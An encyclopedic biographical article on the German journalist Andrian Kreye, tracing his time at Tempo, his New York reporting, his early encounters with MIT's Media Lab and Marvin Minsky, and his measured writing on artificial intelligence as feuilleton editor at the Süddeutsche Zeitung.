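# Andrian Kreye: from New York correspondent to feuilleton editor and writer on artificial intelligence

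## Who is Andrian Kreye, and what is a feuilleton?

Andrian Kreye is a German journalist and author from Munich. He was born on 9 October 1962, according to DLA Marbach's *Kreye, Andrian (1962-)*, his entry in the catalogue of the German Literature Archive. In the mid-1980s he helped found Tempo, a monthly magazine based in Hamburg. He then lived in New York until 2006 as a correspondent for German publications, including, from 2000, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a national daily published in Munich. In 2007 he took over that paper's feuilleton, its section for culture and ideas. He has been an editor-at-large and columnist there since autumn 2020, according to Edge's *Andrian Kreye*, his contributor page at Edge.org, an online forum of scientists, writers and artists. Artificial intelligence became one of his main subjects during his years running the feuilleton. He won the Theodor Wolff Prize,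 a German newspaper award, in 2019 for his writing about it, and it is the subject of the closing chapters of Kreye's *Der Geist aus der Maschine* (2024), a history of the digital world told as a reporter's memoir.

### The feuilleton and the Süddeutsche Zeitung

Feuilleton is French for "small leaf". Parisian newspapers of the early nineteenth century used the word for the strip at the foot of the page, below a ruled line, where they printed theatre criticism and light essays. German-language papers adopted the word and turned the strip into a department with its own head, staff and pages, on a par with politics and business.

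In English-language papers, the arts pages mostly review and preview new work, while arguments about society go to the opinion pages and research goes to the science desk. A German feuilleton also reviews operas and novels, but it can lead with an essay on genetics or constitutional law, and professors regularly write for it. Edge translates the name of Kreye's section as "arts & ideas". Journalists can also work across these fields. Jürgen Kaube, an editor of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), used to be deputy head of its arts section and ran its humanities department. In 2012 a trade magazine named him journalist of the year in the field of science, as Frankfurter Buchmesse's *Jürgen Kaube* notes.

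Several papers with a national readership have such sections, and their editors read and answer one another. A provocative essay in one draws replies in the others, often from people outside the arts, so whoever commissions the essay has some power to choose what the country's educated readers will argue about. A famous example appeared in the FAZ on 27 June 2000, the day after researchers and politicians in Washington announced a working draft of the human genome. The feuilleton filled six pages with part of the sequence, printed as the letters A, C, G and T. No reader could make sense of the letters, but printing them there presented genetics as a matter for the people who argued about novels and philosophy. Earlier that month the same section had printed a translation of the American computer scientist Bill Joy's warning about robotics and genetic engineering. Frank Schirrmacher was responsible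 for both, and when he died, Edge wrote in its headline that he had "set the central issues of our time". Schirrmacher sat on the board of publishers that runs the FAZ, an advantage Kreye never had, because the head of the feuilleton at the Süddeutsche Zeitung works under the paper's editors-in-chief.

The Süddeutsche Zeitung, or SZ, dates from October 1945. Thomas Löffelholz writes in *Theodor-Wolff-Preis 2019* (2019), the prize brochure of the German newspaper publishers' association, BDZV, that the Western occupying powers licensed new papers to people whose democratic convictions were beyond doubt. The SZ received the first licence in Bavaria. It is liberal and somewhat left of centre, and is both Munich's local paper and a national one. Edge's page and an undated speaker's biography, both headed *Andrian Kreye*, call it the largest German-language daily, which can only be right if tabloids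 are excluded, since Bild sells far more copies.

### Tempo

Kreye came to this institution from Tempo, a magazine whose staff looked down on the established press. The media scholar Poerksen (2010) writes in *The Milieu of a Magazine* that Tempo was modelled on Wiener, a glossy Viennese city magazine that Markus Peichl, Michael Hopp and the art director Lo Breier had taken to more than 80,000 copies by 1985. (Poerksen has Wiener starting in 1982, but Wiener itself gives 1979 and credits Gert Winkler, a creative director in advertising, with inventing it.) The Hamburg publisher Thomas Ganske agreed to finance a similar German magazine that was not tied to any one city.

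The team worked in a hurry, producing a pilot issue at the end of 1985 and the first regular issue in the last week of January 1986, with a print run of 400,000 and no readership research. The two dates probably explain why Kreye's contributor page lists him as founding Tempo in 1985, while another biography, which Edge printed with a conversation in Munich, gives 1986. Peichl, the editor-in-chief, was twenty-eight, and Kreye was twenty-three.

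Peichl wanted readers between twenty and thirty who were successful and ecologically minded and had no fixed worldview. His chosen opponents were the 68ers, the generation of the 1968 student protests, who, the Tempo staff believed, now ran the universities, the media and the culture industry. He later argued that the 68ers still talked of solidarity, authenticity and morality, but used the words to protect their own positions and so emptied them of meaning. Younger people who cared about the original meanings could no longer use these words, in his view, so they had to keep quiet about their convictions and instead cultivate surfaces such as fashion, luxury and design. "When content dies, form must revitalize it," he wrote. He insisted that this hedonism was a moral position, an ingenious defence but one that could justify almost any glossy magazine.

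Kreye's description of Tempo in the first chapter of his 2024 book is close to this in substance and even in wording. He presents the magazine as a departure from the ideologies, dogmas and "encrustations" left behind by the generational conflict of the 68ers; Peichl had spoken of their "encrusted remnants". Kreye writes that Tempo gave pop, politics and society equal value as fields of reporting, and treated fashion, music and film as seriously as justice and science. *Behind the words*, an LMU magazine article on the book scholar Erika Thomalla and her 2025 oral history of German pop journalism, quotes him to much the same effect: "We took fashion and pop music just as seriously as politics and social issues". His testimony is consistent, but it agrees so closely with the founding editor's programme that it is better read as the house view than as independent confirmation of it.

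The idea was not Tempo's alone. Diedrich Diederichsen, who edited the music magazine Spex from 1985 to 1990, wanted writers to discuss pop the way they discussed politics, in a complex and "downright serious" manner, according to the Goethe-Institut's *Pop journalism as intellectual protest*. Magazines like Spex mixed pop with left-wing theory. LMU reports that many of the older authors from that world thought Tempo and similar magazines were far too commercial.

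Whether the magazine lived up to the programme has to be judged from the printed issues. Poerksen lists essays on cigarette lighters, fast food, gummy bears and the aesthetics of gym shoes, whose writers examined everyday objects for what they revealed about the present. He also describes stories on serious political subjects. In 1987 reporters posing as employees of an investment company toured ten municipalities in search of a site for a closed camp for people with HIV. Their plan essentially copied the layout of the Sachsenhausen concentration camp. Local officials in eight of the ten were interested, and some made proposals of their own. In the spring of 1988 the staff forged an issue of Neues Deutschland, the daily of East Germany's ruling party, and smuggled some 6,000 copies across the border. The forged issue announced a free press and a competition for redesigning the Berlin Wall.

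These cases count against one scholarly description of the genre. In a 2011 essay, which the study *Zeitgeistjournalismus* (2020) summarises, the literary scholar Thomas Hecken argues that such magazines show politics and economics only as changes in lifestyle and consumption. That is too strong for Tempo, but his further point, that the magazines portrayed only a slice of the generation they claimed to capture, fits Peichl's target group rather well. Kreye's mention of science is harder to check. Tempo ran an exposé on dioxin, but Poerksen's many examples include no story about research itself. The best support is Kreye's own visit to a computing laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1989, as the magazine's correspondent.

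### Reporting in the first person

Media scholars study Tempo chiefly for its reporting style, which they treat as a German form of New Journalism, an American movement of the 1960s and 1970s whose reporters borrowed the techniques of fiction. Tom Wolfe, its best-known practitioner, named four techniques: building a story from scenes, using real dialogue at length, noting details that reveal a person's social standing, and showing events from one person's point of view. Poerksen finds all of them in Tempo, along with the wilder "gonzo" style of Hunter S. Thompson, in which the reporter's own conduct becomes the main subject. Tom Kummer spent a week locked in the basement of the editorial building for an article on solitary confinement. Christian Kracht, later a well-known novelist, wrote about firing Kalashnikovs near the Afghan-Pakistani border. An editor with HIV kept a diary for the magazine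 from February 1992 until his death.

According to Thomalla, the pop journalists reasoned that any report reaches the reader through somebody's perspective, so they preferred to admit this at the outset and write as if no objective view existed. Kreye remembers that he and his colleagues were trying to write from their own lives and drop the external standpoint of the objective reporter. He has kept some of this habit. In the preface to his 2024 book, he promises a reporter's experiences and an eyewitness's memories rather than a historian's analysis.

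According to Poerksen, the results ranged from personal reporting on serious subjects to writing that interested only its author. Eckhart Nickel, for example, reported on driving through Germany in a yellow Porsche and coming home with an ingrown toenail. But some apparently self-absorbed pieces found many readers, such as Helge Timmerberg's on a failed love affair, cocaine and the tax investigators. Poerksen attributes this to their "archetypal actuality", meaning that readers recognised in the private stories their own questions about failure or a wilder life. He thinks vanity became more common in the magazine's last years.

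The undercover stories had a different weakness. The reporters started from a hypothesis, then created the situation they meant to expose by posing as other people. The officials' answers to the camp proposal were real and damning, but the proposal came from Tempo.

### What critics held against the style

The established press attacked Tempo from the start as apolitical, infantile and consumerist, and Poerksen suspects that the abuse mainly strengthened the team's belief that it was an avant-garde. Timmerberg argued that objective journalism is impossible because journalists are human and humans have opinions. Poerksen himself calls this kind of reasoning naive, because it measures objectivity against an absolute truth that nobody can reach while treating its own thesis as certain. It also gives no reason why a reporter with opinions should not check the facts.

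Peichl went further than Timmerberg. He wrote that every magazine produces "pseudo-worlds and pseudo-realities" and asked why Tempo shouldn't do the same. Kummer's career showed that this attitude could lead to fabrication. In 1990 a reader sent in photocopies proving that Kummer had plagiarised part of his reportage on young devil worshippers. The editor kept him on because he didn't want to lose such a gifted writer. Ten years later it came out that Kummer had invented many interviews with Hollywood celebrities, and the two chief editors of the SZ's magazine supplement, which had published him, lost their jobs.

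Another failure at Tempo is less notorious but more relevant to what Kreye praises, taking style as seriously as politics. Many Tempo writers assumed that aesthetics equals ethics, meaning that clothes and taste reveal character. Kracht once wrote a charming review of a book by the novelist Uwe Timm that was largely about Timm's shoes. In March 1992 a Tempo writer judged neo-Nazis by their style too, described them as a muddle of looks taken from other subcultures, and concluded that their hatred was ugly but harmless. That August a mob in Rostock set fire to a building where Vietnamese workers lived.

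*Zeitgeistjournalismus* criticizes Poerksen for relying mainly on conversations with Peichl, one of the people he was studying, and so presenting Tempo as more innovative, and more of a deliberate critique of the media, than it may have been. Poerksen's notes mention interviews with several of Tempo's chief editors, but they were all insiders. The same caution applies to Kreye's recollections and to Thomalla's oral history, which has a foreword but otherwise presents the participants' statements without commentary.

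Ganske closed Tempo on 11 April 1996, while the May issue was in production, because he would no longer carry the losses. By then its style had begun to spread, and Poerksen traces it into Der Spiegel, Die Zeit and the FAZ. Some of its staff also moved to established publications. Philipp Oehmke, who worked at Tempo for a time, now heads the culture department of Der Spiegel, and Kreye went on to run the SZ's feuilleton.

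Little is on record about what Kreye did in the Hamburg office. Edge calls him one of the founding editors, and the BDZV brochure calls him a member of the founding editorial team. Neither names his post or mentions any earlier work in journalism, and DLD's *Andrian Kreye*, a speaker's page from a Munich technology conference, does not mention Tempo. Poerksen's article names many of the magazine's writers but not Kreye, so its charges of vanity and invention apply to the house style and are not evidence about his articles. The first job Kreye describes in his 2024 book is the one in New York, which he started about two years after Tempo's first issue.

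## What did he report and write in his New York years?

Kreye moved to New York as Tempo's correspondent in 1987 or 1988. Edge and the speaker's biography both give 1987, but Kreye writes in his 2024 book that by the spring of 1989 he had been living in the city for a year. These accounts are consistent if he arrived late in 1987 and was rounding down.

For ten years he was a contributing editor, the American title for a regular outside writer, at the weekend magazine of the Frankfurter Allgemeine. The paper closed the magazine in 1999, so he must have started there by 1989, when he was still writing for Tempo. He also worked for German television stations and, according to the speaker's biography, produced several award-winning documentaries, which it does not name. In 2000 he became the SZ's US cultural correspondent, a post close to his later job because a German paper's cultural correspondent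 writes mainly for the feuilleton.

### Nightclubs, gangs and a drug war

Kreye remembers the New York of the late 1980s as a maelstrom of clubs in former ballrooms, banks and factories. He spent his time with the pioneers of hip-hop and the veterans of modern jazz, and met film stars, pop stars and artists. By the spring of 1989, when he was twenty-six, he had also published his first reports from places in crisis, on street gangs in Los Angeles and on the war between Colombia's cocaine cartels and the state.

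He acknowledges that German editors wanted such stories to offset the accounts of dreary cities and sullen people that their reporters were sending from the collapsing Eastern bloc. America offered pop stars and eccentrics instead. Films and television series had romanticised the country's harsh side. Even a trip into the violent ghettos of Los Angeles, with their tattooed thugs in sunglasses, seemed glamorous, he writes. A Tempo writer could easily have fallen for this glamour, since the magazine tended to judge people by their style.

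Kreye also had a private reason for liking America. In Germany he had felt the country's past everywhere, while in New York the present felt like the start of the future. But his own idea of the future rarely went beyond the next deadline, party or trip, and it did not include computers. He thought of them as office machines, and compared people who discussed their memory and speed to hi-fi owners who care more about watts than about music. Tempo had bought him a portable Mitsubishi that weighed almost six kilograms and ran only when plugged in. He wrote his articles on it, printed them and faxed them to Germany, leaving the instructions for connecting the modem in a kitchen cupboard.

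### The Media Lab in 1989

Kreye did not want to visit the Media Lab, a research institute that the computer scientist Nicholas Negroponte had founded in 1985 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge, near Boston. When he did go, he entered a white-tiled building by the architect I. M. Pei and found an almost empty atrium with glass-walled laboratories stacked around it. A doctoral student met him at the desk and talked about the weather for a while. Kreye suspects the student knew that the ideas upstairs were too big to take in during a visit of a few days.

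Negroponte received Kreye in a sunny suite with a conference table, no desk and two Japanese pachinko machines. He wore a tailored suit, and Kreye describes him as having a politician's handshake and a film star's smile. When he heard that Kreye came from Munich, he remarked how beautiful it was there, so close to the Alps. Kreye recognised this as a simple politician's trick but admits that it worked.

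Negroponte then forecast that telephones, books, newspapers, recorded sound, film and television would merge into one new form of communication, with the computer at its centre. He expected this to change society as well as technology, and thought that specialists working separately could not bring it about, so he put computer scientists and mathematicians together with designers, sociologists, media scholars and artists. According to Kreye, broadcasters, publishers and electronics manufacturers paid for this work because they understood Negroponte's promise of the future of media, though they had little use for an abstract idea like artificial intelligence.

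Kreye toured laboratories with names such as "Terminal Garden" and "Vivarium", most of which looked like untidy open-plan offices. The researchers described a newspaper that would sort the news by each reader's interests, a feature film on a single compact disc, touch screens, and wearable computers. One room had a lone Eames chair between walls used as projection screens, and whoever sat in it could control the computer by voice and gesture. It all reminded Kreye of The Jetsons, the cartoon about a family of the future.

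Much of this list has since come true, but Kreye remembers at least one item as more advanced than it was. He writes that a project called the Back Seat Driver was meant to steer cars without human help. In fact James Davis and Chris Schmandt, who developed it at the Media Lab, designed it to speak directions to a human driver, much like today's satellite navigation. Kreye also describes the staff repeating, if not always word for word, Negroponte's dictum that computing was no longer about computers but about living. That sentence is best known from Negroponte's 1995 bestseller *Being Digital*. The researchers may well have talked that way six years earlier, but it is hard to separate what Kreye heard that day from what he read afterwards.

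### Marvin Minsky's remark

Marvin Minsky, who with John McCarthy was one of the founders of artificial intelligence as a field of research, had an office in a corner of the Terminal Garden that the other scientists approached with awe. Kreye did not recognize his name. Minsky had a hawk-like face, horn-rimmed glasses and none of Negroponte's patience for pleasantries. They met many more times over the years, and it always seemed to Kreye that Minsky found small talk a great effort. He warmed up only when the conversation turned to his work, and most readily if the visitor brought an interesting question from outside his field.

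Artificial intelligence was then in one of its "winters", when funders and researchers turned away because the field had promised far more than it could deliver. Minsky had recently argued in *The Society of Mind* that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents. Each agent can do only one simple thing that needs no thought, and intelligence arises when agents are joined in particular ways.

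One of Minsky's students, Danny Hillis, had built a computer on a related principle. An ordinary computer of the time had one processor, which carried out operations one after another. Hillis linked some 64,000 processors so that they could work on different parts of a task at the same time. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, backed his company, Thinking Machines, in the hope of getting systems that could recognise targets and obey spoken commands.

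Kreye assumed that computers were all about power and speed, and Hillis's machine seemed to confirm it. Minsky agreed that the Thinking Machines were a sensation, but said that in future a computer's power would matter less than the number of other computers it was connected to. Kreye did not understand him at the time, but later decided that Minsky had predicted the triumph of the internet.

Kreye is the only witness to Minsky's remark. It is plausible, but many insiders believed the same thing, so Minsky was less alone in his prediction than Kreye makes it seem. In 1989 the network that grew into the internet was already twenty years old, and the computer maker Sun Microsystems had been using the slogan "The network is the computer" for several years. Kreye's ignorance is more revealing than the remark, and he admits it on the chapter's first page: "Back then I understood nothing."

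Kreye's explanation of the term "artificial intelligence" clearly comes from later reading. In 1955 McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a conference at Dartmouth College. According to Kreye, the subject was to be Minsky's "stochastic neural analog reinforcement" calculation, but no grants committee would have understood that phrase, so McCarthy thought up a more attractive one. Kreye calls the new name the first cloud of fairy dust over a technology that is really sorting and arithmetic.

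The awkward phrase in fact referred to a single machine, SNARC, which Minsky had built in 1951 out of vacuum tubes, motors and parts of a bomber's autopilot. It had forty artificial neurons and learned to move through a simulated maze like a rat looking for food. Correct moves earned a reward, and the neurons stored them. The Dartmouth proposal, which Minsky signed with McCarthy, covered much more, including language and abstraction. McCarthy later said that he wanted to set the new field apart from cybernetics, the older study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Kreye is still right that the field's name sounded like science fiction and encouraged people to see more in the machines than was there.

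### San Francisco in 1991

Two years later Kreye found a version of the digital future that he could report on more confidently, because it involved music. In the summer of 1991 he went to a rave called Toon Town, in a hall on the edge of San Francisco's Mission District. The fire department's sign gave a limit of seven thousand people, and he thinks there were more. At two in the morning three young men who called themselves Tasti Box, more a hacker collective than a band, were playing electronic beats on computers and keyboards. The dancers wore neon colours and silly hats.

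In a side room visitors could put on virtual-reality helmets and enter a world of green lines on a black background. In another they tried goggles with pulsing coloured lights that were supposed to harmonise their brainwaves. Hardly anyone drank alcohol. The bar sold "smart drinks", which were food supplements. People also took "smart drugs", some of them medicines for dementia or poor concentration, in the hope of thinking better. Kreye tried them. He attributes the tingling in his head to the loud music, and his cheerful alertness to the excitement of discovering a new pop culture.

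He knew the New York clubs well enough to see what was new about it. Downtown Manhattan had doormen, black clothes and codes that excluded outsiders, and its prestige depended on knowing things before other people did. At Toon Town everyone was supposed to join in. The ravers told him about techno-shamans and about a world community that would form over the internet, have access to all knowledge and create a "world spirit". Punk and New York's downtown scene had broken with the hippies, but the ravers saw themselves as the hippies' heirs and were sure that computers would finally bring about the Age of Aquarius. Kreye did not find this spirit in Silicon Valley, an hour's drive to the south. He remembers office blocks behind ornamental shrubs, the smell of gardenias and people who were friendly but guarded.

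The day after the rave, one of the organisers took him to a Victorian terraced house in Haight-Ashbury, the old hippie quarter. A Macintosh stood among piles of records and boxes of cables. The organiser used it to connect to the Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link, known as The Well, where members conversed in writing. Stewart Brand and Larry Brilliant had founded it in 1985. Brilliant was a doctor who had worked on the United Nations campaign against smallpox. Brand had travelled with the novelist Ken Kesey's band of LSD enthusiasts and then published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a cross between a magazine and a mail-order list that recommended hammers, desktop calculators and books on glass-blowing, self-hypnosis and cybernetics. Many people in digital culture regard the catalogue as a paper forerunner of the internet.

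Kreye calls The Well the first social network on the net, but the discussion system Usenet had been running since 1980. Still, The Well did more than most such systems to make journalists and artists curious about life online.

The chapter then goes back to events that Kreye did not witness. In October 1972 Rolling Stone sent Brand and the photographer Annie Leibovitz to a computer-game tournament at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, which McCarthy ran. The assignment was much like Kreye's own in 1989, when a magazine for young readers also sent a writer from the counterculture to look at computer people. Brand understood what he was seeing, and he opened his article by announcing that computers were coming to the people, ready or not.

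Kreye published these two scenes thirty-five and thirty-three years after the events. Whatever he wrote about them at the time would be better evidence, because it would show what struck him before he knew which details would matter, but it is not readily available online. The book establishes that he met Minsky and Negroponte early, and his willingness to look foolish makes the account more believable. It does not show that he was an early expert on AI. By his own account, he was a pop-culture reporter who responded much more readily to a rave and a chat network than to a theory of mind.

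### War zones and four books

The books that came out of Kreye's reporting before he took over the feuilleton had other subjects. *Aufstand der Gettos* ("Uprising of the Ghettos") is a 284-page book that the German National Library classes as a collection of reportage. Kiepenheuer & Witsch in Cologne reprinted it unaltered in 2017. It is number 316 in the publisher's KiWi series, which suggests that the original dates from the early 1990s, close to the Los Angeles riots of 1992.

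Edge describes it as a book on minority cultures in the United States, which sounds gentler than its German subtitle, "the escalation of racial conflicts in America". The library's keywords include social unrest and violence. Subtitles are partly meant to sell books, and this one fits Kreye's recollection that German editors wanted an America that was both dangerous and exciting.

The biographies mention the other three books in only a phrase each, without publishers or years. *Grand Central* is a collection of short stories, a natural sideline for someone trained at a magazine that borrowed the techniques of fiction. *Berichte aus der Kampfzone*, "Dispatches from the Combat Zone", gathers his work from Bosnia, Colombia, Rwanda and Sudan. Bosnia was at war from 1992 to 1995, and Sudan's civil war lasted for decades. Neither biography dates his trips, so he may have reached Rwanda during the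 1994 genocide or after it. The speaker's biography calls the book an anthology of his "experiences", which may mean that he wrote about the wars in the first person, as was the style at Tempo.

*Broadway Ecke Canal* is about New York before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Kreye had lived in the city for well over a decade when they happened. The title refers to a street corner in lower Manhattan, little more than a kilometre from the World Trade Center.

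## How did he bring AI into the feuilleton he edited?

Kreye moved from New York to Germany in 2007 and took over the SZ's feuilleton, according to Edge. He seems to have shared the job from the start with Thomas Steinfeld, a literary scholar who had come to the SZ from the FAZ, although Edge gives the impression that Kreye ran the section alone. Universität Luzern's *Curriculum Vitae* lists Steinfeld as head of the section from 2007 to 2013, and Brandenburg (2007), in a theatre magazine, already gives him that title. From 2015 Kreye shared the post with Sonja Zekri, who had reported for the paper from Moscow and Cairo. Both gave it up in 2020.

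Kreye therefore should not get sole credit for the section's direction over those thirteen years. It is safer to credit him with the turn to AI, because he wrote the main articles himself and introduced the series that followed.

### Schirrmacher's example

Kreye explained what he admired in an editor when he reviewed *Reclaim Autonomy*, a book of essays on the digital world, in February 2018. The book came out of a symposium that Jakob Augstein, publisher of the weekly Der Freitag, had dedicated to Frank Schirrmacher, who had printed the genome in the FAZ. In the review, which Edge published in English as *Schirrmacher's Heritage* (2018), Kreye complains that surprisingly few intellectuals deal with the ways science and technology are changing society. He writes that Schirrmacher was one of the first who did, and that he had a gift for starting the right debates before their time. He also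 criticizes the rival FAZ, where he thinks Schirrmacher's spirit has conspicuously faded from the feuilleton.

He thought that nobody could claim Schirrmacher's inheritance because the debates had moved on. Schirrmacher had written in a pioneering age that allowed both utopian and dystopian readings, while digital conferences now had to deal with "a brutal present". He recommended Edge, which had also been an important source for Schirrmacher, to anyone who wanted to know where the debates were heading.

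Kreye quotes three questions from the forum's last annual survey. The biologist David Haig asked what use the 1 percent would have for the other 99 percent. The anthropologist Dorsa Amir asked whether the brain stores its simplest bits of information in single neurons, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks asked whether something without a self-contained body could be conscious. Kreye takes the last two questions as signs that scientists were thinking much more about AI, though Amir's question is about brains.

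He was hardly a neutral judge of the forum. He is listed as a contributor to Edge's annual question for 2015, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, and by 2017 Edge was introducing him as a longtime contributor.

### Brockman and the third culture

John Brockman, the man behind Edge, is a New York literary agent who negotiated large book deals for scientists such as Daniel Kahneman and Richard Dawkins. In 1981 he started the Reality Club, a series of gatherings in pubs, lofts, museums and living rooms, and in 1996 he moved the discussion to the web. He also gave dinners, which the founders of Google, Amazon and Facebook attended when they were still precocious newcomers, according to *The Overdue Debate* (Kreye, 2019). Kreye describes Brockman there as a mixture of King Arthur and Dorothy Parker.

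Brockman calls his programme "the third culture", a phrase that goes back to the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow. In 1959 Snow complained that literary intellectuals and scientists no longer understood each other, and he later hoped for a third group that could talk to both. Kreye uses the phrase in roughly Snow's sense, for a union of the natural sciences and the humanities. But under Edge's own definition, quoted in Technology Bloggers' *The Edge of Knowledge*, scientists and other empirical thinkers are "taking the place of the traditional intellectual" in explaining who we are. Kreye's milder version suited a German feuilleton much better, since traditional intellectuals were its contributors and a good part of its readers.

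### London, October 2017

In October 2017 Kreye flew from Munich to London for a twelve-hour discussion of AI among a few dozen scientists, engineers, artists and writers at City Hall. It was that year's "marathon" run by Hans Ulrich Obrist, director of London's Serpentine Gallery. Every year Obrist brings together people from unconnected fields to discuss one big subject. Kreye's essay led the front page of the SZ's weekend edition, and Edge published part of it in English as *We Are in the Presence of a Formidable Creature* (2017).

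Most of it is reporting. The novelist Adam Thirlwell and the literary scholar Marina Warner proposed the djinn of the *Thousand and One Nights* as a symbol for the new digital forces. The djinn is a spirit of smokeless fire that grants wishes, but whoever lets it out of the bottle does not know what its powers can do.

Here Kreye gives his own opinion, calling the approach "just right". He argues that people could grasp the networked computer only after writers supplied two metaphors, William Gibson's "cyberspace" and the "surfing" that the librarian Jean Armour Polly wrote about in 1992. Before that, people had talked of digging and browsing, which sounded tedious.

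The argument is a natural one for a culture editor because it gives novelists and critics a role in a debate among engineers. But Kreye places "cyberspace" in the last volume of Gibson's *Neuromancer* trilogy, in 1982. Gibson coined the word that year in a short story, and *Neuromancer*, the trilogy's first volume, followed in 1984. The "surfing" metaphor also made the internet attractive without helping people understand how it would affect them, so a good metaphor may be of little help in judging a technology.

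Murray Shanahan, a specialist in cognition and robotics who had advised the makers of the film *Ex Machina*, was more wary of images. He showed a diagram that related human consciousness to other conceivable forms, from animals and plants to rocks and planets. He said that AI would need a place in this scheme, and that humans and their language would change along with it. The phrase "formidable creature" in the title is his.

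His example was a game of the board game Go from March 2016, in which AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol. Many experts thought the program's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Kreye writes that the move tore Lee out of his chair, but Lee had already gone out for a cigarette and found the stone on the board when he came back. Shanahan concluded that we should be careful about measuring AI by human characteristics. The move supports this, since AlphaGo had calculated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. But the same figure makes the move less inexplicable than Kreye suggests, because the program had learned from enormous numbers of games that unusual moves could win.

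Kreye does not mention that the djinn breaks Shanahan's rule. A djinn is rebellious and has a will and a temper, and Shanahan warned against reading such traits into machines.

Kreye was most interested in a disagreement during a discussion that Brockman moderated. Andrew Blake, the director of the Alan Turing Institute, called AI an incredibly exciting intellectual adventure and did not want horror scenarios to slow it down. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and president of the Royal Society, replied that the first industrial revolution had brought progress but also enormous poverty for a hundred years, or three generations. He said nobody knew what the automation of mental work would bring, or whether humanity would ever catch up with it. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, blamed the nuclear industry's decline on its habit of playing down risks, and wanted AI's uncertainties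 dealt with soon.

Kreye does not say who was right. In the English version, two of the three speakers are worried and Tallinn speaks last, so a reader would probably finish it more anxious than Kreye was a year later.

### A book, a talk and a prize-winning article

The SZ published Kreye's book on dealing with artificial intelligence, *Macht euch die Maschinen untertan*, under its own imprint. It probably appeared in October 2018, the date given on the page for his TEDx talk of the same name. Edge dates the book to 2019, but Kreye gave the talk at a Munich theatre on 18 November 2018, and the page introduces the book as his latest.

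The title means "Make the machines subject to you". Germans who know Luther's Bible will recognise Genesis 1:28, in which God tells the first humans to fill the earth and make it subject to them. Edge's translation, "The Subjugation of Machines", loses this allusion, which the speaker's biography preserves with "A Creation Mandate for Machines", after the theologians' name for the verse. The command makes people responsible for what machines do and implies that people are able to rule them.

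Kreye set out his position at length in "Berührungspunkte" ("Points of Contact"), which the SZ printed six days after the talk and BDZV reprinted in its prize brochure. The article begins in Vancouver, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil told about fifty invited guests that in the 2030s people would connect their brains to a digital neocortex, an artificial extension of the brain's outer layer. Kurzweil predicts this will give them an IQ of 2,000, which Kreye compares with an estimated 210 for Goethe. Nobody in the room objected. Kreye notes that such prophets also point investors to the next gold rush.

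Kreye places the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking at the other extreme. Musk considered AI worse than nuclear weapons. Kreye then defends Hawking, saying the press had misquoted him, and gives a longer passage in which destruction is only one of several possibilities. But Hawking had also told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race, so the press had not invented his alarm. Kreye thinks both camps sound like the Book of Revelation, with one expecting the apocalypse and the other the rapture.

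He preferred to look at what AI could already do, and went to Rome. Researchers at Roma Tre university were teaching software to read medieval manuscripts from the Vatican's secret archive, which has 83 kilometres of shelves. The program divides each handwritten word into windows of half or a third of a letter, then fits the pieces together using statistics about the language. It needs more than fifteen thousand steps to read the Latin word *sententie*. Six hundred Italian school pupils had helped by identifying five million characters. Kreye calls the software a stubborn beast and asks whether anyone who has seen it learn to read, stroke by stroke, can still fear superintelligence.

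Rome was a convenient example for this argument, since AlphaGo, which he had written about a year earlier, had learned much faster. His other reasons for calm are no stronger. He writes that a human brain runs on 20 watts, while a supercomputer with similar computing power would use a billion dollars' worth of electricity a year. This only counts against copying a brain with the hardware of the time, and AlphaGo had beaten Lee without copying one. He also relies on philosophers who argue that computers will never be conscious, and concludes that AI will never be more than "the karaoke machine of human intelligence". But an AI could be dangerous without being conscious if it were very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

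Kreye makes this point in the best part of the article. He argues that the real danger comes from programs with a narrow task and extreme power to carry it out. Facebook and Twitter designed their algorithms to connect people and keep them on the site. Fear, hatred and malice kept people there longest, so the algorithms promoted them. He blames the result for the rise of populists in Europe and the United States, and for lynch mobs in Myanmar, India and Mexico. This is too simple to fully explain populism, but the mechanism is clear, and it requires neither a four-digit IQ nor a mind. People who expect a catastrophe from more capable systems worry about much the same mechanism. Kreye dismisses their conclusion without saying why a stronger program would be easier to stop.

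Kreye thought the next stage was taking shape in Austin, Texas, where the designer Mark Rolston showed him Cortex 5, a kit for joining ready-made AI functions like Lego bricks. Rolston hoped a teenager in a basement could use it to build an AI. In Munich, the IBM scientist John Cohn, whom Kreye presents as a cautious optimist, told him that developers were beginning to share the same basic structures, so safety mechanisms could be built into them.

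Kreye ends hopefully. He considers the superhuman and the apocalypse equally unrealistic, but compares underestimating the next phase of digitisation to ignoring climate change. He argues that the digital society was learning from its mistakes, citing the ethical guidelines that researchers and entrepreneurs had drawn up at Asilomar in California and the Partnership on AI, an association with some seventy members. Both efforts were voluntary, and Facebook was one of the Partnership's founders.

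The article won the Theodor Wolff Prize on 26 June 2019. According to Edge's headline, Kreye won for the AI series, which had been running since March, but BDZV's *Theodor-Wolff-Preise 2019 für Daniel Schulz, Gregor Peter Schmitz, Maris Hubschmid, Marius Buhl* (2019) names only "Berührungspunkte". The prize was worth 6,000 euros, and 438 journalists entered across all categories. The theme of Kreye's category was "World in upheaval – democracy in danger?", which his article addresses mainly in its passage on social networks. Another nominee, Anna Hunger, had exposed the fascist chat messages of an aide to two members of a state parliament.

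The jury said briefly that it particularly liked his deliberately unexcited, and therefore untypical, approach to AI. This praise was for his tone more than for whether he was right. Calm may have been especially welcome that year, after Der Spiegel revealed in December 2018 that its much-decorated reporter Claas Relotius had invented parts of his stories. The jury's chairman admitted to reading the entries with a little more suspicion than usual.

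### The series of 2019

The SZ opened its series on 15 March 2019 under the title "Der Geist in der Maschine". *Geist* can mean ghost, spirit or mind. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the English equivalent, "the ghost in the machine", to mock the idea that an immaterial mind operates the body. Kreye's 2024 book, "Der Geist aus der Maschine", changes "in" to "aus" ("out of").

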